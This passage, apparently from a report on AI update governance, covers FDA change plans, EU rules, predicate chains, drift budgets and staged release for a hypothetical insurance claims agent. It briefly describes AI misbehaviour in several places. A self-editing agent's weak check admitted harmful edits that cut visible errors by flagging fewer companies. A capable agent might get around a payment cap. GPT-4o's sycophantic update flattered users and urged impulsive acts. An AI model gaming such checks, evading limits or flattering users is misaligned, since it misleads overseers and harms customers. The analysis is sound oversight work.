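1. The manufacturer lists the retraining in its plan. The pass marks are a significant fall in false alarms and a loss of sensitivity below 3 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The FDA approves the plan with the device.
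2. The manufacturer collects new data and sets aside 1,000 unstable episodes and 5,000 stable hours for testing.
3. It retrains the model and runs both versions on the test data. False alarms fall from 500 to 400, which is a significant improvement.
4. The new version misses 30 episodes that the original detected and detects 25 that the original missed. Sensitivity therefore falls by 0.5 points, and the upper limit on the loss is about 1.7 points. The change passes.
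5. The manufacturer records the results, updates the label, informs hospitals and releases the new version without another application.

If the new version had missed 45 episodes that the original detected, the measured loss would have been only 2 points, but its upper limit would have been about 3.4, so the manufacturer could not have released that version.

In the FDA's second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer needs a new application to add this to the device's stated uses, because the plan included no method of testing predictions.

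*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update made under a plan. Fibresolve is software that reads chest scans to help diagnose a lung-scarring disease. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity is missing, the software uses version 1.

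The plan set a 10-point margin for any loss of sensitivity or of specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

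Version 2 passed easily, but the test allowed a large loss of sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 41%, a loss of 10 points would mean missing about a quarter of the cases that version 1 found. The two versions disagreed on only 10 of the 300 patients, so the test provides little evidence about rare errors. Still, the case shows that a plan can cover a substantial change to a model if the task and test stay the same.

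### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers use change plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, studied AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%) had a plan. Of these plans, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The researchers considered the low use a missed opportunity and could not identify why more manufacturers did not use plans.

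*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. The reviewers scored the public documentation on eight points, and the average was five. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or stated how far performance could drift before the manufacturer had to retrain. The plans themselves may contain more, since manufacturers can keep trade secrets out of the summaries. For 9 of the 34 devices, the FDA's database and the device's summary did not match.

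Both studies examined what manufacturers report, not how well devices perform after planned updates. An approver who wants to copy the method can learn from the FDA's rules, but has little evidence about how well those rules work.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. If the provider predetermines a change at the first conformity assessment and describes it in the technical documentation, the change is not a substantial modification and needs no new assessment.

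The Act is much less specific than the FDA's guidance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. A provider could list exact changes and pass marks, or write only that it will retrain the model on recent data. For credit scoring and insurance pricing, the Act also lets providers do the conformity assessment themselves, so no outsider has to read the plan before the system enters service. An approver who adapted Article 43(4) for the claims agent would do well to add two of the FDA's requirements: a test for every change and a review of the plan by someone other than the insurer.

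### Fixing the weights and changing the scaffolding

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, applies the idea to AI agents that process loans. Under this proposal, the weights stay fixed and are identified by a hash, and the system may rewrite only its scaffolding, which includes the agents' instructions, their use of tools and the arrangement of their tasks. Akhtyamov argues that a supervisor can read an edit to the scaffolding, link it to a cause and reverse it, and that none of this is practical for a change to the weights.

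The system proposes its own edits. One process adjusts a single task, for example by raising a threshold. If that fails repeatedly, another process replaces the whole task with an alternative from a fixed library. Every proposal then has to pass an automatic gate, which tests it on past cases. Let b be the number of cases that the old scaffolding got wrong and the new one gets right, c the number that went the other way, and n the number of cases in which that kind of error was possible. The improvement is

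g = (b − c)/n

The gate admits the edit if the lower end of the 95% range for g is above zero and the edit causes errors in no more than 0.5% of the cases the old scaffolding got right. The system logs every decision before an edit takes effect, and each log entry includes a hash of the one before, so nobody can remove a rejected edit from the log without detection.

Akhtyamov tested the gate in a simulation of an agent that decides whether to flag companies because of who owns them. Partway through, the legal rule changed, so the agent flagged too many companies. One proposed edit was to stop flagging companies whose owners appear on official lists. Among 4,561 companies that should have been cleared, the edit removed 287 false alarms and added 4, which lowered the false alarm rate by 6.2 percentage points. But it also let through companies with listed owners that should have been flagged.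 This made the agent wrong on 12.9% of the cases it had been getting right, so the gate rejected the edit.

For comparison, Akhtyamov ran the same system with a simpler check, which admitted any edit that reduced the number of visible errors.

| | With the gate | With the simpler check |
|---|---|---|
| Edits proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Edits admitted | 144 | 550 |
| Harmful edits admitted | 0 | 309 |
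| Runs in which the agent ended up missing over 10% of the companies it should flag | 0 of 90 | 49 of 90 |

The simpler check failed because staff reviewed every flagged company but only 5% of the cleared ones, so the system could reduce visible errors just by flagging fewer companies. The claims agent has the same problem, because an honest customer whose claim is refused will complain, but a fraudster who gets paid won't.

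The gate also blocked correct edits. When it checked edits against the old legal rule, it rejected all 8,490, including the correct one 470 times. People therefore have to write the new rule and relabel the past cases before the system can adapt. In the hardest setting, the 0.5% tolerance blocked the correct edit in half the runs. Raising it to 1% fixed this without admitting a harmful edit.

The simulation tested only the gate. Simple programs played both the agent and the proposer of edits, and the library already contained the right answer. A language model that wrote its own instructions could propose far more varied edits. People who can read an edit may still be unable to predict its effect, as the large swings in accuracy from prompt formatting show. The gate also does not protect against a provider changing the rented model that the scaffolding uses.

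Akhtyamov suggests that a provider could use Article 43(4) by documenting in advance the possible edits and the gate they must pass. That is plausible if the edits come from a fixed list. If a language model can write any instruction, the documentation can describe only the gate, and the plan depends on how good the gate's test is.

### Whether a plan can cover a general-purpose model

A change plan needs a stated purpose, limits on the kind of change, and a test with a pass mark. A new general-purpose model has no stated purpose or limits on the kind of change, and it has tests with pass marks only for individual tasks.

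| | Patient monitor | New general-purpose model | Claims agent built on that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Detect unstable patients | None; people use it for anything from coding to medical advice | Pay motor and home claims of up to $5,000 and refer the rest |
| Bounded change | Retraining on more of the same signals | The developer can describe the training but not all its effects | The model may change in unknown ways, but outside software limits what it can do |
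| Test with a pass mark | Missed episodes and false alarms | Available for single tasks, not for all uses | Serious errors on logged claims |

The FDA's main limit is that a change must keep a device within its intended use, so it cannot restrict a model that has no set purpose. The lack of bounds on what retraining can change is harder to fix. Retraining the patient monitor may also alter all its weights, but the monitor still either sounds an alarm or stays silent, so a test can count false alarms and missed ones. A general-purpose model can change in ways that nobody thinks to test. For example, Betley and colleagues' models gave harmful answers about unrelated subjects after training on insecure code.

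New abilities cause a similar problem. When the maker of the patient monitor noticed that its software could predict instability, it had to apply for permission to offer that feature. A new general-purpose model may have many abilities that its developer neither planned nor measured, and users can try them on the day of release.

A developer or insurer could reply that the plan need not cover the whole model. The FDA reviews software by function, meaning a distinct purpose of the product, and asks manufacturers to consider how a product's other functions might affect the one under review. The claims agent has one function, and unrelated improvements to the model, such as writing better poetry, don't matter for it. Fibresolve's maker was able to add a neural network under its plan because the software was still used to answer the same question.

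This reply is right about prompts, data and filters, and partly right about new models. The claims agent's function has a purpose and a test, but an agent with tools can cause harm in more ways than a program that answers yes or no. For instance, a more capable model might find a way around the payment cap. The plan therefore has to keep the agent's tools the same and require new tests of its safeguards.

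The insurer also can't write the protocol's section on retraining, because the developer trains the model and decides how. The review *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that even a device plan doesn't permit "unrestricted model replacement". For the claims agent, a reasonable compromise is to agree on the tests for a successor in advance, but to let a successor that passes them start only under human review.

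### A change plan for the claims agent

A plan for the claims agent could allow four changes, none of which alters the payment cap, the types of claim or the agent's permissions.

| Planned change | Limits | Pass mark | What a pass allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | No change to the rules for referring claims to staff | No added serious error in 35,000 new claims; fewer than 5% of decisions change on claims that the edit doesn't concern | Release |
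| New repair prices | Same supplier and format | At least 95% of payments are within 10% of the staff's figure, on 500 claims that staff have priced | Release |
| Stricter fraud filter | The filter may only block more payments | It stops every trial forgery that the old filter stopped, and refers at most 1% more of genuine claims | Release |
| Successor model | Same developer; the developer answers questions about training | No added serious error in 50,000 new claims; ordinary errors rise by less than 2 points in each type of claim; the model accepts none of 3,000 forgeries; the safeguards block 15,000 varied attempts to break the rules | A start under human review |

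Usama and Qadir's leakage test can provide the evidence for the 5% limit on prompt edits. The insurer has to name the claims that an edit concerns before running the test.

The figure of 35,000 is the number of claims the insurer receives in the four weeks between prompt revisions (1,250 a day × 28 days), which it can replay with the new prompt. If the replay shows no added serious errors, it supports a rate of such errors below 3/35,000, or about 1 in 11,700, which is just under the target of 1 in 10,000.

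Testing a successor takes 40 days' worth of claims. If every test uses only new claims, the insurer must skip a prompt revision before it can test a new model.

Requiring zero errors also blocks some good changes. An edit that added serious errors at a rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the target, would still fail about 30% of the time. An edit that added them at twice the target rate would pass less than 0.1% of the time. The approver could allow one error and require a test on more claims, but the plan has to include this choice before the test, or the insurer will be tempted to make it after seeing the result.

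When a change fails, the insurer records the result and keeps the current configuration. It may revise the change and test it again on new claims. Changes that the insurer wants to release together must also pass the tests together, because a prompt that works with the old repair prices may not work with the new ones. After each release, the insurer gives the approver and its claims staff a short note listing the plan version, the change, the test results and the kinds of claim where decisions are likely to differ.

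Suppose that Fable 5.1 passes all its tests, and staff notice that it is also good at negotiating repair prices with garages. The insurer would like to give it an email account so it can negotiate on every claim. This falls outside the plan, even though it could save money without raising any payment. The agent would need a new tool and authority to make offers on the insurer's behalf, and none of the tests measures whether those offers are fair or binding. The insurer can start using Fable 5.1 for claims under the existing plan, but it needs a separate approval before the agent writes to any garage.

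## Small changes that add up over many updates

The change plan for the claims agent lets the insurer release a prompt edit if it changes fewer than 5% of the decisions it isn't meant to affect. If the insurer edits the prompt every four weeks, it can make ten edits in 40 weeks. Even if every edit passes this test, the agent could end up deciding a large share of claims differently from the version the approver assessed.

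### How the steps add up

Usama and Qadir, who devised the leakage test, also prove a limit on the total change. Let ℓₜ be the share of all inputs on which update t changes a decision outside its declared region. After T updates, consider the inputs that lie outside every declared region. The share of all inputs that are in this group and get a different decision from the last version than from the first is at most

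ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T

This holds because a decision can't differ between the first and last versions unless at least one update changed it. Ten updates that each change 5% of decisions can therefore change up to 50% in total. The total reaches 50% only if each update changes decisions on different claims.

If each update instead changes the decisions on a random 5% of claims, independently of the other updates, each claim has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of keeping its original decision through all ten. About 40% of decisions therefore end up different if none changes back. If the only possible decisions are to pay or refer, a second change restores the original decision, and the share that ends up different is (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/2, or about 33%.

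| Updates | Largest possible change | Independent changes, never reversed | Independent changes, two possible decisions | Confidence that ten-percent doubts all prove unfounded, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 5 | 25% | 23% | 20% | 59% |
| 10 | 50% | 40% | 33% | 35% |
| 20 | 100% | 64% | 44% | 12% |

Real updates may cause less drift than this, because they tend to change the same borderline decisions. Usama and Qadir compared pairs of different updates and found that both updates changed 15–35% of the outside decisions changed by at least one, compared with 4–12% expected by chance. If all ten updates affected the same 5% of claims, the total could never exceed 5%. The approver has to measure the total because it can't be worked out from the ten separate results.

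The last column of the table applies to no-worse-than claims. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in each of ten claims that a version is no worse than the one before. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In the worst case, no two claims can be false together, so the ten 10% chances of error add up to 100% and the chance that all the claims are true is zero. The last version could still be better than the first, since one good update can make up for a bad one, but the assessor can't show this from the ten claims alone. To keep 90% confidence in the whole chain without assuming independence, the assessor would need 99% confidence in every step.

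Statistical tests have the same problem, because each has its own chance of passing a bad update. Usama and Qadir keep the total risk of a wrong certificate at 5% by giving later updates a smaller allowance. Update t gets 6 × 5%/(π²t²), which is 3% for the first update and 0.03% for the tenth. This requires little extra testing. With the settings used earlier, an update with no leakage passed after 73 inputs. Under this schedule, the first update would need 85 and the tenth 197. But if test results decide which versions the developer releases, each test needs fresh inputs or a much smaller allowance.

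### Comparing each version only with the last

Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". It can occur when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the previous one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software. They counted an update as acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose.

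In the first simulation, each new version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated with each update. Every version was acceptable compared with its predecessor, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Twenty such updates would lower each measure by 12.5 points. When the simulated approver compared new versions only with the latest approved one, both measures ended significantly below where they had started.

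Comparing every version only with the first one has a different weakness. In another simulation, the software improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between 10 rounds of decline and 10 of improvement. A version could lose much of the earlier improvement and still pass, because it was compared with a poor original. This rule performed about as badly as approving everything.

Feng and colleagues controlled the decline by requiring each new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved before it. The approver tests it against the oldest version first and stops at the first failure. However, in the simulation with alternating improvement and decline, comparing only with the latest version gave the best average performance because it approved good updates more readily.

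These results assume that the patients stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such error guarantees fail if the data change over time. Insurance fraud does change, so the insurer would need recent claims for each comparison, even when one of the versions is old.

### Medical devices approved by comparison

Under a process called 510(k), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a medical device that is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an earlier device, and so on, back to devices sold before federal regulation began in 1976.

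The best-known example of what can go wrong is the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces its predicates back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 versions of the hip socket component. About 13% of patients in England and Wales with the implant needed another operation within five years to repair or replace it, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy recalled it worldwide in 2010. By then, about 93,000 people had received an implant from the ASR family, according to *Living with a recalled implant*, a study of patients' experiences.

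The chain went back to three hip implants used before 1976. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) quotes Ardaugh and colleagues as saying that manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hip implants. This did not break the chain, because even a recalled device could serve as a predicate if the company had withdrawn it voluntarily and no court had found it mislabelled (UCSF, *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients*, 2013).

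The ASR XL also combined features from different predicates, and no earlier device had all of them. The claims agent could go wrong in the same way if the insurer combined a prompt approved with Fable 5, a filter approved with a different prompt, and a newly approved tool.

One failed implant doesn't show that comparison usually fails. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* examined 2,118 hip devices approved from 1976 to 2020 and found that only 34 (1.6%) had been recalled for design problems. But 32 of 51 devices approved in the year to May 2020 had at least one predicate in their ancestry that had been recalled for such problems. A recalled predicate removes part of the evidence for a device's safety, though the device may still be safe.

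Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 2023, 668 (96.7%) went through the same 510(k) process, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter et al., 2023) examined AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 and found that more than a third had a direct predicate that did not use AI. The approval of a conventional image viewer, for example, is little evidence of how often a neural network will miss a tumour.

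The chains continue to grow. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that the AI devices cleared in 2024 had 141 different main predicates, 91 of which used AI. The FDA had cleared 137 of these predicates through 510(k) as well. Few devices have later clinical trials to make up for this. In radiology, AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only 3 of 1,059 AI devices had registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time.

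### Reference models in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice also lets developers rely on comparison with another model, but with tighter limits. Appendix 2 of its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), reduces a developer's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The developer compares the two models separately for each systemic risk, such as help with cyberattacks.

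A safe reference model must meet three requirements:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models.
- The developer has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

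The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, although the developer may disregard small gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk. Third, the developer must have no reason, including any known difference between the models, to think the risk has materially increased. Where information is uncertain, the developer must allow a wide enough safety margin.

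If a model qualifies, its developer is exempt from hiring outside evaluators before release and, according to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from giving them free access afterwards. The developer also needn't publish a summary of the Model Report or, if the model qualifies for every identified risk, update the report every six months. It still has to justify the comparison in the report it sends to the AI Office.

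Because of the benchmark condition, this route suits a smaller model better than a stronger successor. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Anthropic's Opus (large), Sonnet (medium) and Haiku (small) at the same time. If the developer shows that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it has little left to do for those two.

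The Code doesn't clearly prevent a developer from building a long chain of such comparisons. On a strict reading, a model that was exempted from parts of the full assessment can't become a reference for the next one. But the exemption from outside evaluation is part of the Code's own assessment rules, so a developer might argue that its model completed everything those rules required. An approver who borrows the clause should state explicitly that a model accepted by comparison can't serve as a reference.

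The Code also accepts models from before July 2025 without a full assessment, much as 510(k) accepted devices from before 1976. But the Code's third requirement excludes models with known unacceptable risks, while 510(k) did not exclude the three old hip implants despite their bad records.

If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference for the dependent model or complete the duties it had skipped. This improves on 510(k), but six months is too long for an agent that acts on its own. Suppose investigators find that 10 of the claims agent's 40,000 payments thought to be clean had gone to fraudsters, a rate of 1 in 4,000. A successor approved by comparison, if it had the same fault, would make about 45 more bad payments in six months.

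### Ways to limit drift

The most direct remedy is to compare each new version with the last one that received a full assessment. To see how much this helps, suppose that every prompt edit adds a serious error on 1 claim in 35,000. Each edit has a 37% chance of passing the plan's replay of 35,000 claims. If the insurer discards failed edits and keeps trying, ten will pass within about two years. The agent will then make an extra serious error on 1 claim in 3,500, almost three times the target rate.

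If the insurer had compared each edit with the originally approved version, the errors from earlier edits would have counted too. The second such edit would have had a 14% chance of passing, and the third 5%. The tenth version would have had about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing, provided staff recognised the errors.

The insurer needs access to the old version to do this, and the developer may retire it. Logged decisions can partly substitute for it, but if the insurer tests on the same log repeatedly, it may end up tuning the agent to those claims. The simulations by Feng and colleagues also show why the insurer should keep comparing updates with the latest version. Otherwise, it could lose improvements made since the assessment.

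A drift budget limits the total change since the last full assessment. Usama and Qadir's sum provides a basis for such a budget, but it covers only inputs outside every declared region. If ten edits each declared a different 8% of claims, the limit would apply to only the remaining 20%. The budget therefore also needs a cap on the combined size of the declared regions.

Full reassessment at fixed intervals can find problems that comparisons miss, such as a fault that every version shares or a new kind of fraud. On its own, it does little to limit drift. If reassessment is yearly, the insurer makes about 13 prompt edits in between, and if each edit changes 5% of decisions, together they could change up to 65%. Reassessment is also burdensome, because it puts the agent back under human review for at least 30 days.

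Passing a withdrawal down the chain keeps later approvals from remaining in force after the evidence for them has failed, though it doesn't slow drift. The approver has to record which earlier version each approval relied on. If that version turns out to be unsafe, the approver can immediately find and reopen every approval that depended on it, which the 510(k) rules did not require.

These remedies deal with different problems, and an approver can combine them. The full assessment matters most because it tests the agent against a fixed target of 1 serious error in 10,000 claims, however many versions the insurer has released. In a long series of comparisons, the baseline can move steadily away from where it began.

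### A drift budget for the claims agent

The approver could add the following limits to the change plan, all measured against the last fully assessed configuration:

- Decisions outside the declared areas may change on at most 10% of all claims.
- The declared areas may together cover at most 40% of claims.
- A replay of 35,000 new claims must show no added serious error.
- Ordinary errors must rise by less than 2 points in each type of claim.
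- A full reassessment is due after a year, even if the agent is within every other limit.

Suppose the insurer makes five prompt edits. Each changes fewer than 5% of the decisions it isn't meant to affect, so each meets that part of the original plan. All figures are shares of all claims.

| Edit | Declared areas so far | Outside decisions changed by this edit | Running sum | Outside decisions that differ from the assessed version |
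|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm damage | 5% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Windscreens | 14% | 2% | 5% | 4% |
| Theft | 22% | 4% | 9% | 7% |
| Water damage | 34% | 3% | 12% | 9% |
| Garage labour rates | 39% | 4% | 16% | 11% |

The direct comparison in the last column is lower than the running sum because some edits change the same claims or reverse earlier changes. With 35,000 claims, the direct comparison's margin of error is only about 0.3 points. An insurer that had lost access to the assessed version would have to use the running sum, and its budget would run out at the fourth edit instead of the fifth.

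The fifth edit exceeds the budget, so the insurer can't release it under the plan. The insurer can revise the edit to affect fewer other claims, or ask for a full assessment of the configuration. If that configuration then completes 30,000 payments under human review without a serious error, it becomes the new reference and the budget resets.

The approver can use the 10% limit to tell when the agent has changed so much that the old assessment no longer describes it well. Like a leakage certificate, the limit can't replace the separate check for serious errors.

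A successor model has no declared area, so every changed decision would count against the budget. Under the plan, it starts under human review anyway and becomes a new reference once it has its own clean record. An insurer that adopts each new Fable model would make only about three prompt edits between full assessments, while one that keeps Fable 5 for a year would make 13 and be much more likely to reach the budget's limit.

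## Putting a new version into service and withdrawing it

Once Fable 5.1 has passed its tests, the insurer has to try it on real claims to re-establish the part of the approval that the change put in question. Suppose the approver counts half of Fable 5's record, so the new version needs 10,000 clean payments of its own. The insurer can introduce it in stages. At first, nobody acts on the new version's decisions. It then works under human review, pays a small share of claims on its own, and finally takes over all of them.

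### Shadow running

In shadow running, both versions receive every live claim. Fable 5 acts on its decisions, while the software only records what Fable 5.1 would have done. Unlike a replay of old claims, a shadow run includes current fraud and repair prices, and it shows whether Fable 5.1 can handle live databases and heavy traffic. At 1,250 claims a day, the run covers 10,000 claims in eight days without risk to any customer. The insurer has to block Fable 5.1's tools from changing anything, or Fable 5.1 might pay a claim that Fable 5 has already paid.

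The main weakness is that engineers can't see the results of decisions that weren't carried out. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes this problem for a safety monitor in a self-driving car. When the monitor allows a manoeuvre, engineers can judge that decision by what happens next, but when it brakes, a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. They then have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on how they model other drivers.

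For the claims agent, many disagreements are easy to settle. If Fable 5 refers a claim that Fable 5.1 would have paid, staff investigate it anyway. But as in a replay, the insurer can't see how customers would have answered Fable 5.1's questions or how fraudsters would have adapted to it. The approver can reasonably count shadow decisions only on claims where staff can establish the right answer and the new version would not have changed what the customer did.

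Human review fills part of this gap, because the new version deals with customers itself while staff check each payment before it goes out. The insurer still needs to see how the new version performs without that check.

### Limited release

In a limited release, the new version acts alone on a share of claims. These have to be chosen at random because a record built on easy claims would not show how the version performs on ordinary work.

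With full traffic of 1,000 payments a day, Fable 5.1 would make its 10,000 payments in 10 days. With 5% of traffic, it would need 200 days, more than twice the 12 weeks between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. After 12 weeks it would have made 4,200 payments. Together with the 20,000 credited from Fable 5, these would support a claim that the serious-error rate is below about 1 in 8,100, but not that it is below the target of 1 in 10,000.

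Staff may not discover an error for weeks, and the agent keeps paying claims in the meantime. Giving the new version a small share of claims limits how many it pays before they find the error. It doesn't make an error on any one claim less likely. If Fable 5.1 makes a serious error on 1 claim in 500, the first will come after about 500 claims on average, whether it handles them in ten days or half a day.

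| Share of traffic | Days to make 10,000 payments | Payments in 12 weeks | Serious errors during a 30-day delay, at 1 in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 4,200 | 3 |
| 12% | 83 | 10,080 | 7 |
| 25% | 40 | 21,000 | 15 |
| 100% | 10 | 84,000 | 60 |

The 12% share seems just large enough to finish before the next version arrives. But if staff need 30 days to recognise a bad payment, only payments from the first 54 days can count as clean by the end of the 12 weeks, so the share has to be at least 19%. If staff fully investigated the new version's payments within a week, the losses during the delay would fall by about three-quarters at any share, and the evidence would arrive sooner.

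### How much further operation a clean record supports

The insurer can start with a small share and increase it as the clean record grows. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows how fast the share can grow by calculating how much more a system can do before the risk of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit. This is easier to work out than whether the system will be safe for its whole life.

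*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies the idea to a new type of airliner. Flight tests might amount to 1,000 flights, whereas the Airbus A320 series had already made more than 62 million. The tests can help support a claim about the first six months, when few aircraft are in service, but not one about 62 million flights. Experience from those six months then helps support a claim about the next six, when the fleet is larger.

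Early operation is valuable because a small chance of a very bad system can account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025) supposes that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most 1 flight in 10 million, while the other 10% have one on 1 flight in 100. A passenger on a new model would face about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident per flight, almost all of it from the bad models. A bad model would soon have an accident, so the estimated risk falls quickly if early flights are accident-free.

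Let P be the assessor's confidence that the system has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, it fails on each task with an unknown probability q. After n clean tasks, the chance that the next m tasks will also be clean is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

Bishop and colleagues use the value of q that gives the lowest result, a form of conservative Bayesian inference that Strigini and Povyakalo set out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013). The result then depends almost entirely on P and the ratio m/n. The table shows how much further operation a clean record supports if the assessor wants to be 95% sure of no mishap.

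| Confidence P before operation | Further operation, as a multiple of past clean operation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.72 | 0.5 |
| 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 3 |
| 0.92 | 5 |

This method suits failures that a good version would never produce, such as a runaway error, in which the agent pays the same claim again and again. It doesn't suit the acceptance of forged invoices, because even a good version might accept one. Suppose the assessor is 82% confident that Fable 5.1 can't make a runaway error, and Fable 5.1 has handled 500 claims under human review without one.

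1. In the worst case, a faulty version makes a runaway error on about 1 claim in 670. It has a 48% chance of handling 500 claims without one.
2. The 500 clean claims therefore reduce the chance that Fable 5.1 is faulty from 18% to about 9%.
3. If it is faulty, it has a 52% chance of a runaway error in the next 500 claims.
4. The overall risk for those 500 claims is about 5%.

The insurer can therefore double the new version's record each week.

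| Week | Clean claims at the start | New claims in the week | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 7% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 14% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 29% |
| 4 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 57% |
| 5 | 8,000 | 7,000 | 100% |

Fable 5.1 would reach 10,000 claims on day 30, including the 500 reviewed claims. The assessor is 82% confident that the fault doesn't exist, so the total risk of a runaway error is at most 18%, however long the agent runs. A slower expansion would not lower that limit, so an approver who finds 18% too high needs a stronger reason for confidence before the release.

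The calculation depends on the number of tasks rather than days, so 20 clean days at 5% of traffic support another 20 days at 5%, but only one day at full traffic. Bishop and colleagues make the same point about car fleets. If P is 0.92, a clean year supports five more years for a fleet of constant size. If the fleet grows steadily from zero, total operation increases with the square of time, so the clean year supports only √(5 + 1) − 1, or about 1.45, more years.

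They also say the argument fails if the system has a single mishap or changes. An update therefore restarts the calculation unless the insurer can show that the change did not reduce safety.

For complex systems, which are unlikely to be fault-free, they suggest replacing "no fault" with "a very low failure rate". This works only while the expected number of failures is negligible. Fable 5's record supports only the claim that its serious-error rate is below about 1 in 13,000. At that rate, a new version that was just as good would still have a 4% chance of making a serious error in the next 500 claims. The insurer can therefore use the argument to decide how quickly to release the new version, but it still needs the 10,000 clean payments to support its error-rate target.

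### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A limited release is useful only if the company measures the right thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

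The new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update based on the good results, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, it was clear that the update had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The update had been in service for roughly four days, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

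A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people while the company was watching for problems. A larger comparison test might not have helped, because people often rate agreeable answers highly. The insurer could misjudge its claims agent in the same way, since customers would probably be happier with a version that overpaid them.

OpenAI said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when those concerns rest on testers' judgement and the measurements look good. It added sycophancy to its release tests, planned to offer an optional early trial of some updates, and promised to explain the known limitations of updates, even small ones. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

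### Checking which version is running

A staged release also depends on knowing which version made each decision. Salako and Muhammad recommend recording the version and configuration with every decision where practicable. But the record is reliable only if it names the right version, and an insurer that rents its model can't confirm this by checking the weights against a hash. It can pin the version, so that its software requests one specific release instead of the newest. This prevents accidental switches but doesn't prove which model the developer serves.

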